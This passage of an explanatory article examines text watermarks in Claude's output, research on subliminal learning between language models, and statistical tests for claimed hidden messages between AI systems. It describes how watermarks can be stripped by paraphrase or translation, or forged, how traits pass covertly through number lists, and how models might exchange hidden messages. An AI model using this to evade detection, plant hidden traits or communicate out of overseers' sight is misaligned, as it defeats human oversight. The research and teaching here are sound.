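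Dathathri and colleagues tested whether people could notice the watermark. They sent some Gemini requests to a watermarked model and a similar number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings of about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percentage points and that of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test with 3,000 questions, raters who saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side had no significant preference.

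These tests don't rule out every effect. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their usual settings make answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied. This is expected, because two answers that reach the same four tokens get the same seed, so the tournament tends to favour the same words in both. The watermark can therefore add slightly to the repetition that makes people suspect a message, but the repeated words have no special meaning.

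### Short, factual and rewritten text

The watermark works badly where Claude has little choice about what to write next. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" will do, so the key can't affect the choice. The same is true of "4" after "2 + 2 =" and of much computer code, though comments in the code leave more freedom.

In the simplified detector, a word that Claude had to use matches the key half the time by chance, so it only adds noise. If Claude chose freely at 300 places in a text of 1,000 words, the expected number of matches is 575, which is nearly five standard deviations above the chance level of 500. If it chose freely at only ten places, the expected number is 502.5, and the difference of 2.5 is too small to detect against the chance variation of about 16.

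Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the mark also covers text that Claude has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Meanwhile, a publisher can print an article written entirely by AI without a visible label if a human editor has checked it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. Infostart explains that this is an exception to the labelling rule for texts on matters of public interest.

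Stan is right about the scope of the mark, since Anthropic applies it to whatever words Claude chooses. But a proofread text consists mostly of the author's own words, which Claude copies. Anthropic says a handful of corrections may be too few to detect, and the figures above support this. Stan's complaint is stronger when Claude edits more heavily. The detector cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude thoroughly revised, and a person who asks Claude to translate her own essay will get a marked translation, because Claude chooses every word.

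Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Infostart notes that translating the text into another language and back, or running it through an open model on a home computer, can also destroy it. Dathathri and colleagues confirm that paraphrasing by another language model weakens the watermark. They also warn that someone could forge one, so even a strong result doesn't prove that the operator's model was involved.

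The detector also can't identify text from other companies' models, which would be written with a different key or none. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text generated before the company added the mark to a given model won't have it, and Sonnet 4.6 may not mark its text reliably if a developer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

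Most people can't run the check themselves. As of November 2026, Anthropic offered its detector only as a private preview to organisations such as regulators, newsrooms, fact-checkers, universities and independent researchers, and to companies that have to check their own use of Claude. A student accused because of a detector score would have to rely on one of these groups to repeat the test.

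## Number lists that pass a preference from one model to another

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described a transfer of information that, unlike a watermark, needs no designer or key. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the model on those lists, it began to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called the effect subliminal learning.

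### From owls to numbers and back

The experiment has a teacher and a student, which start as the same model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats it with the original code. The teacher's instructions say that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time, and end with "Imbue your answers with your love for the animal." The teacher then gets a few numbers between 0 and 999 and a request for up to ten more.

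A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, so the word "owl" can't get through. In this reproduction, each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, and 10,000 of them went into the training set after filtering. The student trained on those 10,000 without seeing the instructions about owls, then answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

In the best-known run, the teacher and the student were both OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reported that the student chose owls more than 60% of the time. Students of a teacher with no favourite animal chose owls 12% of the time.

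The neutral teacher is the most important control. Training on thousands of number lists could change a model's answers about animals whatever the teacher preferred, but the neutral teacher's students had the same kind of training. The experimenters change only the teacher's preference, keeping the request, the filter and the training fixed, and the student's answers change with it. The teacher's preference is therefore the sender's variable. Nobody has made a comparable change in the supposed message behind a chatbot's favourite number.

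Suppose a teacher is equally likely to be owl-loving or neutral, and an observer asks its student for a favourite animal. If the student says "owl" 60% of the time when the teacher is owl-loving and 12% of the time when it is neutral, learning whether the answer is an owl gives the observer about 0.19 bits of information about the teacher. If she asks 20 times and concludes that the teacher is owl-loving only if the student says "owl" at least seven times, she will be right about 99% of the time.

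Other preferences can pass through the numbers. When van der Weijden and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for Donald Trump, its student, a Qwen model, named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students trained on lists from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. If such a drop is reliable, it still carries information about the teacher, though an observer who expected a rise would misread it.

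*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found a similar dependence when the student was trained on a biased model's choices between answers instead of its numbers. Training on the original choices raised the student's preference for the target animal, and training on swapped choices lowered it.

### What is different about the lists

Van der Weijden and colleagues counted the numbers in 30,000 answers from a teacher model with a preference for pandas. Some numbers came up unusually often, mostly ones with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678. The same numbers were also unusually common in the control lists. They reflect a general bias towards certain numbers and carry no information about the preference for pandas, although a person looking for a code would probably start with them.

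They also trained a simple program to tell the panda lists from the control lists. Given one of each, it would pick out the panda list about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that the two sets were not meaningfully separable, which is fair for single lists. But the student trains on 10,000 lists. If the 3-point edge is real, the program would be right on about 5,300 of 10,000 such pairs, six standard deviations above the 5,000 expected by chance. A difference too small to see in any one list can be clear in the whole set, as with the matches in a watermarked text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that also process images, and in one test the gap between biased and control students grew with the number of examples.

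How often each number occurs may be enough to pass on a preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recorded how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then made artificial lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies, which removed any meaningful order. The artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which sharply reduced the transfer. So both the frequencies and the order seem to carry the preference, in proportions that depend on the model.

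The transfer generally grew stronger as van der Weijden and colleagues shortened the numbers from three digits to two and then one. They had expected it to weaken, because the teacher can put less information into shorter numbers. They suggest that with fewer possible numbers, the same difference is concentrated in fewer tokens. Even single digits provided more than enough capacity. Each can carry at most 3.3 bits, so 10,000 lists of ten digits could carry more than 300,000 bits, and picking out one of ten animals takes only 3.3.

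### A small step from the same starting point

Learning to imitate a teacher model's numbers can, surprisingly, change a student model's answer about animals. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when the teacher and student start with the same weights.

An imaginary model has only two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. Its tendency to write a certain number is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Someone makes a teacher with a stronger preference for owls by raising a to 1.1. This also raises the teacher's tendency to write that number from 2 to 2.1.

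The student starts with both weights at 1 and trains only to match the number score of 2.1. Both weights affect that score equally, so training raises each to 1.05. The student's liking for owls has risen from 1 to 1.05, half as much as the teacher's did, although nothing in the training measured it.

The general argument has the same form. Let d be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J describe how the number outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jd. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, the step is proportional to JᵀJd. Its component in the teacher's direction is proportional to

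d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. The step's component along that change is zero only if the change had no effect on the number outputs.

The argument depends on the weights having the same effects in both models. If a model's liking for owls were 2 − a, the same training on numbers would reduce it.

The theorem also covers only a single small step, while real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls it a local statement and notes that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a whole training run in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned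 meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, which also changed its extra outputs. The student began with the teacher's starting weights and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

The student then recognised about 55% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%. On about 78% of its training steps, the update pointed slightly in a direction that improved digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. But when Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the three extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the small alignment caused the transfer, at least in a network of this size.

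### Which tokens carry the preference

Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation of the transfer in language models. They suggested that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. If so, the owl lists would contain something like a code word, but one that came from the model's design. However, Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still transferred when they trained only on numbers without such links.

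Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to "divergence tokens", the few points in a list where teacher models with different favourite animals would write different next tokens. Training on those tokens alone preserved the transfer, while leaving them out weakened it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more or less likely each token was under a biased prompt than under neutral ones. In lists from a Qwen model with a preference for owls, five tokens accounted for an average of 67% of the total difference.

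In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal mostly shifts a model's internal activity in one direction, which they could represent as a vector and add or remove. When they removed the vector while the teacher wrote its lists, nearly all of the transfer disappeared, even though the instruction was still there. When they added the vector without the instruction, the lists still passed on the preference. Training on the lists shifted the student's activity in a similar direction.

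This helps to predict which preferences will transfer. In a Qwen model, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name those animals, and students didn't acquire those preferences from the lists either. Students even learned random vectors that matched no recognisable trait, which an observer who only asked about favourite animals would miss.

### Different models and different instructions

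Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between models with different starting weights, as their theorem would suggest. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on their vectors. When they shifted an OLMo model along its own vector for a preference, it became worse at predicting the numbers of a Qwen model with the same preference.

Tang and colleagues have since found transfer between different models, though it is much weaker. They compared students of biased teachers with control students across many training settings. The table shows how many students of biased teachers were more likely to name the target animal than any control, and the median gain among those students.

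| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

They calculated that chance would rarely put more than 5% of students above every control in any of these rows. The results don't contradict the theorem, which shows that shared starting weights can be enough for a small step, but not that they are necessary. Sharing starting weights also didn't always help most. Among the OLMo models, pairs that shared only training text had a median gain of 3.4 points, compared with 2.1 for pairs that shared only starting weights. The strongest transfer between different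 Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text, so transfer between different models may be weaker in practice.

Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, went further and argued that the effect depends on the training method. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, whose size is controlled by a setting called the rank. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect doesn't always require LoRA.

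Nief and colleagues' finding about instructions may matter more to anyone looking for the effect. They trained a Qwen student on number lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, with standing instructions that called the student ChatGPT. At one LoRA rank, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourites when the instructions called it ChatGPT, but in only 0.9% when they called it Qwen. Anyone who tested it only under the Qwen instructions would have concluded that the lists had not passed on the preference.

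They call subliminal learning an "unstable channel", and *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* similarly warns that changing any one of many variables can remove it. This limits how far the owl results generalise. In the successful runs, though, the students still differ according to their teacher's preference, so those results aren't an artefact like ChatGPT's favourite number. Most of these experiments also test simple traits. Cloud and colleagues caution that more work is needed on how complex traits might transfer, according to a Nature Asia notice about the version they published in *Nature* in April 2026.

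### Channel, cue or neither

Live Science wrote that language models are "secretly teaching each other" bad habits, but none of these experiments found that a teacher intends to pass anything on. The effect also occurs without the instruction to imbue answers with love for the animal, which might seem to supply an intention. Blank and colleagues got the same effect by adding a vector instead, and Cloud and colleagues got it from teachers that had acquired their preference through training.

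The whole arrangement, including the training and the questions afterwards, is still a channel, because an observer can learn the teacher's preference from the student's answers. Lecture notes from MIT similarly say that the lists carry enough information about the teacher's trait for the student to acquire a related tendency. A person who only reads a list of numbers can't tell that the teacher preferred pandas, and a student built on the wrong model may not pick up the preference either.

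The lists are best described as cues, like the deer's limp, because the teacher didn't write them to inform anyone. Selection didn't make them signals either, because the teacher, unlike the sender in Skyrms's urn game, finishes writing before the student's training starts, so nothing the student learns can change the lists.

That would be different if someone used the effect on purpose. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher model. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers and calculated which numbers would push a small Llama model towards or away from naming elephants. They then trained the model on the lists but skipped the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants. The model's rate of naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%, while skipping the same share of numbers at random left it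 near its original level.

Long and Paulo chose which random numbers to skip so as to produce a preference for elephants, though the numbers themselves had nothing to do with elephants. Their result also means that a student's preference for elephants doesn't by itself show that a teacher with the same preference wrote its training data. The comparison with a control is needed to rule out other causes.

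One could also argue that subliminal learning is neither a channel nor a cue, because training on the numbers makes the student favour owls without informing it, or anyone else, that its teacher did.

This is a fair description of the student, and a good reason not to say that the teacher told it anything. But someone who knows how the student was made can ask it about animals and learn which preference its teacher had, just as a doctor who examines the person with the cold may learn something about the people that patient has met. The person questioning the student is then the receiver, and the student is part of the channel.

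## How to test a claimed message

In the owl experiments, researchers could tell that a preference had passed through the number lists because they had chosen the preference themselves and trained control students for comparison. Someone who suspects a message in a chatbot's answers can use the same method.

### A claim about closing words

Suppose a user puts a secret in a chatbot's standing instructions, either "The parcel is in Lisbon" or "The parcel is in Oslo", and tells the chatbot not to mention it. He then asks for a short description of a garden. After a few dozen of these conversations, he becomes convinced that the last word of the description reveals the secret.

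A sceptical friend offers to test this. She first asks him to name the sender's variable. This is easy, because the variable is just which of the two sentences the chatbot received. She also asks for a reading rule that turns any closing word into a guess at the secret. He says that a word beginning with A to M means Lisbon and one beginning with N to Z means Oslo, since he has often seen "light" with the first and "snow" with the second. Before collecting any new answers, she writes down the rule, the number of runs she will do, and what she will count as the last word if an answer ends with a question to the user.

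Before each run, she tosses a coin to choose the secret. She keeps the model, the request and the settings the same, and starts a new conversation each time. If she tested Lisbon in the morning and Oslo in the evening, a change in server load or a model update could make the closing words differ. The coin also simplifies the arithmetic, because if the closing word has nothing to do with the secret, reading "light" as "Lisbon" will be right half the time, even if the chatbot ends nine descriptions in ten with "light".

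The temperature has to be above zero. At zero, a hundred runs might repeat the same two texts, one for each secret. If each text's last word were equally likely to fall in either half of the alphabet, then one time in four the rule would be right about both by luck and score 100 out of 100.

Finally, a short program, or a person who doesn't know how the coin landed, applies the rule to the new answers. Hiding the result matters most when an answer is unclear, because a person who knows that the secret was Oslo may count an answer ending in "snow-light" as ending in "snow".

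### Sixty-two right out of a hundred

Suppose the rule gives the right secret in 62 of 100 runs. Guessing would average 50 correct, with a standard deviation of 5, and would reach 62 or more about 1% of the time. The result is fairly good evidence if the user tested only one rule.

But suppose he had tried 20 rules on the same hundred answers, including the number of letters in the word, whether it ended in a vowel, and whether it named something you can touch. If the rules succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one reaches 62 is 1 − 0.9895²⁰, or about 19%. If they overlap, the chance depends on how much, but it can't exceed 21%, which is 20 times the chance for one rule.

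| Right out of 100, at least | Chance for one rule | Chance for the best of 20 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.4% | 60% |
| 62 | 1.0% | 19% |
| 65 | 0.18% | 3.5% |
| 70 | 0.004% | 0.08% |

A simple remedy is to divide the error rate she will accept by the number of rules. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% with 20 rules, she should test each rule at the 0.25% level, which takes 65 right to pass.

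People rarely know how many rules they have tried. The user looked at a few dozen answers, noticed which words went with which city, and chose a rule that fitted them. If he had 100 answers with 11 equally common closing words, and assigned each word to the city it had appeared with more often, he would get about 64 right on average even if the words were unrelated to the secret. The same rule would get only about 50 right on 100 fresh answers, so the answers that suggested a rule can't be used to test it.

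The 1% is the chance that guessing would pass the test, not the chance that there is no message. Suppose the friend thought beforehand that one such claim in a thousand is true, and that a true one would make the rule right 62% of the time. Such a rule would get at least 62 right in about 54% of tests, so a single pass multiplies her odds that the claim is true by about 50. That raises the probability from 0.1% to about 5%, which makes the test worth repeating, but she shouldn't be convinced yet.

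### Information that chance supplies

The user may say that his alphabet rule was crude and that the closing words hold more information than it extracts. Mutual information seems to avoid this problem because the friend can estimate it without a reading rule, from a table of how often each word came with each secret. Suppose she sorts the words into 11 groups, one for each of the ten most common words and one for the rest, and gets an estimate of 0.07 bits. This looks like a better result, because a rule that was truly right 62% of the time would convey only about 0.04 bits.

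She should expect 0.07 bits from chance alone. With 100 runs, each group has about nine answers. Nine answers can't split evenly between two cities, and a third of the time they will split six to three. Every uneven split counts as information in the formula, and because the estimate can't be negative, uneven splits in different groups add up instead of cancelling out.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the average size of this error. With r possible states, s possible outputs and n runs, it is approximately

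(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

For 2 secrets, 11 groups of words and 100 runs, the error is 10/138.6, or about 0.07 bits. Bâ's own example is about car insurance, with three age groups of drivers and four levels of claim. The true mutual information between age and claims there is about 0.014 bits, but the error with 100 drivers is about 0.043 bits, three times as large.

Subtracting the expected error gives a better estimate, but the remainder could still be due to chance, because the error varies from one set of runs to the next. Bâ connects the error with a standard test of independence. Under that test, she would need an estimate above about 0.13 bits in the closing-word example to rule out chance at the 5% level.

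Finer categories make the problem worse. If she didn't group the words and every description ended with a different one, each word would appear with only one city. The formula would return the full entropy of the secrets, about 1 bit, even if the words were unrelated to the secrets. Repeating the experiment wouldn't reveal the error, since she would get about 1 bit every time. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) found this pattern in measurements on neural networks. The estimates varied by about 0.15 bits between repetitions when there was plenty of data for the number of categories, but by only 0.025 bits when data were scarce and the error was largest.

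The friend can avoid most of these formulas by shuffling the labels. She leaves the 100 closing words in place, shuffles the list of secrets, and calculates the score or the mutual information again. Shuffling breaks any connection between words and secrets, so any remaining match is due to chance. If she does this 999 times and nine of the shuffled values are at least as high as the real one, the real value is among the top ten of 1,000, which would happen about 1% of the time if the words and secrets were unrelated. If the user has 20 rules, she can record the best of the 20 scores after each shuffle and compare his best score with those. This works even when the rules overlap.

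Neuroscientists use the same method to test whether a brain cell's activity carries information. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* shuffled each cell's data 100 times and used the average of the shuffled values to estimate the error. It counted a cell as informative only if its real value was higher than all 100 shuffled values.

### Ruling out the other explanation

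Suppose the friend now tests the alphabet rule alone on 400 fresh runs, and it is right in 248. Guessing would do that well about once in a million tries, so the closing word does depend on which sentence the chatbot received.

This doesn't prove that the chatbot is revealing where the parcel is. The word "Oslo" in the instructions may make wintry words more likely, and "snow" is in the second half of the alphabet. To test this, she rewrites the secrets so that each names both cities: one says that the parcel has left Oslo and is now in Lisbon, and the other says the reverse. The rule should still work if the closing word depends on the parcel's location, but the score should drop if it depends on the city names.

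Suppose the rule's accuracy drops to 203 out of 400 under the new wording. Its true accuracy is then probably between 46% and 56%, so one as high as the original 62% is very unlikely. The user had found a real cue, but it showed which city name was in the instructions.

She could change other things, depending on the cause she suspects:

- A different model. If "snow" also follows "Oslo" in a rival company's chatbot, a common association in the training text is a more likely explanation than a private code.
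- Different seeds. If the first runs reused a short list of seeds, the same few random draws may have produced the pattern, and it should disappear with new ones.
- Different tokens. Spelling the city with spaces between its letters changes how the tokenizer cuts it up. An effect that belongs to one token should disappear, as the trouble with " SolidGoldMagikarp" did when someone changed a letter.

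Before each change, she and the user should agree on what his claim predicts. Otherwise, he can explain any result afterwards, for example by saying that the chatbot noticed the new wording and switched codes. Each new explanation is another rule and needs to be tested on fresh answers.

### Messages that nobody uses

In the closing-word test, a person reads the output. Claims that two AI systems are communicating with each other need a further test. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished two properties that researchers had often treated as one. "Positive signaling" means that a speaker's messages depend on what it has observed or is about to do. "Positive listening" means that the messages change what the listener does.

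The experiments used pairs of small neural networks that learned by trial and error. In each round, both players saw a table showing how many points each would get for every combination of moves. They took turns sending one symbol, with no points deducted for sending it, and then moved at the same time. The points in the table changed at random every round, and the players' interests only partly matched. In the smallest game, each player had two moves and four symbols, and in the largest, eight moves and ten symbols.

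Lowe and colleagues measured signalling by the mutual information between a player's symbol and its own next move. It was clearly above zero, and in one example a chart clearly showed a player announcing its moves. To measure listening, they changed the symbol, kept the table of points the same, and calculated how much the other player's choice of move changed. It hardly changed in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

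They then trained new players while a program replaced each symbol with a random one before the other player saw it, so sending symbols could not have helped either player. The table shows how much an observer could learn about a player's next move from that player's original symbol, converted to bits.

| Training | 2 moves | 4 moves | 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Symbols replaced before they arrived | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
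| No training of the part that picks symbols | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Separate networks for symbols and moves | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The last row suggests the cause. In the normal design, the same layers of the network prepared both the move and the symbol. Those layers learned to sort the tables of points by the best move, so anything calculated from them, even a symbol picked by untrained weights, tended to reflect that sorting. When each player had separate networks for the move and the symbol, most of the information disappeared.

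The symbols were therefore cues, produced as a by-product of learning to play. The other player would have gained little from them, because it could predict the move about equally well from the table of points.

Some researchers had reported low message entropy as a sign of communication. Lowe and colleagues also pointed out that entropy measures neither property, since a player that sends the same symbol in every situation has low entropy. The ten 17s are not evidence of communication for the same reason.

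This failure shows that even when a message depends strongly on its sender, no one may be listening, though they did not claim that the failure is common. Later that year, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the distinction between signalling and listening to help agents learn to communicate, by building in a preference for both.

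### Tests on language models

Some recent systems let one language model pass its internal vectors directly to another instead of writing text. Developers usually judge these systems by whether the second model gets more answers right. Zhang and Emu (2026) argue in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that such a gain doesn't show that the second model used the message's content. They compare three conditions: the real message, no message, and a message the first model produced for a different problem.

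On one set of mathematics problems, the real message raised a small Qwen model's score by 15 percentage points, and a message about a different problem raised it by 8.33. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on the message being about the right problem. On an easier set, receiving any message of that kind lowered the score by 6.17 points, while the content of the real message raised it by 5.17. The net change was −1 point, so someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that no information was getting through.

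Replacing a message with one from another problem is a better control than removing it. Lowe and colleagues warned that a neural network may fail when an input it normally receives is suddenly missing, even if that input never carried any information.

A working channel gives a much clearer result. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) tested pairs of models in which one had a fact that the other needed to answer a question. The second model's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 72.9% with the right message, but was only 9.3% with a message from an example that had a different answer. When the researchers changed the fact given to the first model, the second changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%. In a harder task with a larger model, accuracy was 100% with the right message, 9.8% with no message and 0% with a wrong one.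 If the receiver had ignored the content of the messages, it would not have done worse with a wrong message than with none.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested for listening in a case closer to a suspected number code. Pairs of agents based on the same language model played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent chooses whether to cooperate. Before choosing, each agent sent the other ten numbers with no agreed meaning. The researchers calculated the mutual information between the most frequent number an agent received and that agent's choice, then compared the result with the value from shuffled data.

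The researchers ran this test for many combinations of model, game and assigned personality. In single-round games, 21 of 60 combinations showed a significant dependence when the agents were told to send a message, and 23 of 57 did when they were only asked for random numbers. Chance would give about three in each case. When a program supplied the numbers instead, none of 53 combinations showed a significant dependence. That comparison was slightly unfair because random numbers seldom repeat, so the most frequent one is not very informative. A fairer measure, based on the average size of the numbers, found a significant dependence in 3 of 53 combinations for the program's numbers and 28 of 117 for the agents' own.

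Buscemi and colleagues conclude that the agents' choices responded to the numbers, but their design allows another explanation. Some pairs consisted of a cooperative agent and a selfish one, and in one game the cooperative agent typically sent 3s and the selfish one 5s. The cooperative agent then receives 5s and tends to cooperate, while the selfish one receives 3s and tends to defect. If the analysis pools both agents, as theirs did, the received number will predict the choice even if neither agent read it. They don't mention keeping the two roles separate in the shuffling. Each agent also saw its own numbers before choosing, and the agent that wrote second was replying to the first agent's numbers, so the first agent's own numbers could have influenced both its choice and the reply it received.

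A swap like the one Zhang and Emu use would show whether an agent responds to the numbers it receives. The experimenter would replace those numbers with numbers from another run, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's choice changes. The comparison with the program's numbers can't show this, because the program's numbers don't depend on anyone's personality and aren't replies to anything.

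Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that the agents shared a code, and their examples support that caution. In 18 of 50 runs of a game called Stag Hunt with one cooperative and one selfish agent, the first agent sent only 4s and the second sent only 3s. The first agent then cooperated in nine of those runs and defected in the other nine. The 4s came from the game's table of rewards and looked deliberate, but an observer could not have used them to predict whether the agent would cooperate or defect.

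### What a result can and can't establish

A score near 50 out of 100 would count against the user's claim, but only for the variable, rule and conditions that the friend tested. How strongly it counts depends on the number of runs. If the alphabet rule were right 60% of the time, it would reach the pass mark of 62 out of 100 in only about 38% of tests. With 400 runs and a pass mark of 224, it would pass in about 95% of tests. Guessing would reach either pass mark about 1% of the time.

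Test conditions can matter even more. The student model that had picked up a preference for wolves showed it when its instructions called it ChatGPT, but almost never when they called it Qwen. Memory can matter too. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), where language models played Lewis's signalling game, agents that kept a private notebook benefited from more possible signals, while agents without one did worse once there were too many to track. A test that starts a new conversation for every run would miss a code that needs a long shared history.

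Every test described here can miss a code with a good secret key. Without the key, the word choices that carry a SynthID-Text watermark look like ordinary random ones, so the alphabet rule would score about 50% on both marked and unmarked text. Failed searches therefore can't prove that a text contains no code. But this is true of any text, so it is no reason to suspect this chatbot in particular. A user who responds to a failed test by claiming there is an unknown key has abandoned his reading rule, which was the only part of his claim that anyone could check.

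Because the friend chose the secret by coin toss, a high score on fresh answers shows that the secret affects the closing word, but not that anything in the chatbot is trying to reveal it. The players whose symbols never arrived would also have passed this kind of test, though nothing in their training rewarded them for informing anyone. Evidence of a purpose would have to come from how the pattern developed.

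Successful cooperation doesn't show that two parties mean the same thing by a signal. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes pairs of artificial agents that learned to coordinate almost perfectly. About half the time, the two interpreted the signals differently, and each would have used them differently if they had swapped roles. This did no harm while the pair stayed together, but agents that had learned this way could not adapt to new partners.
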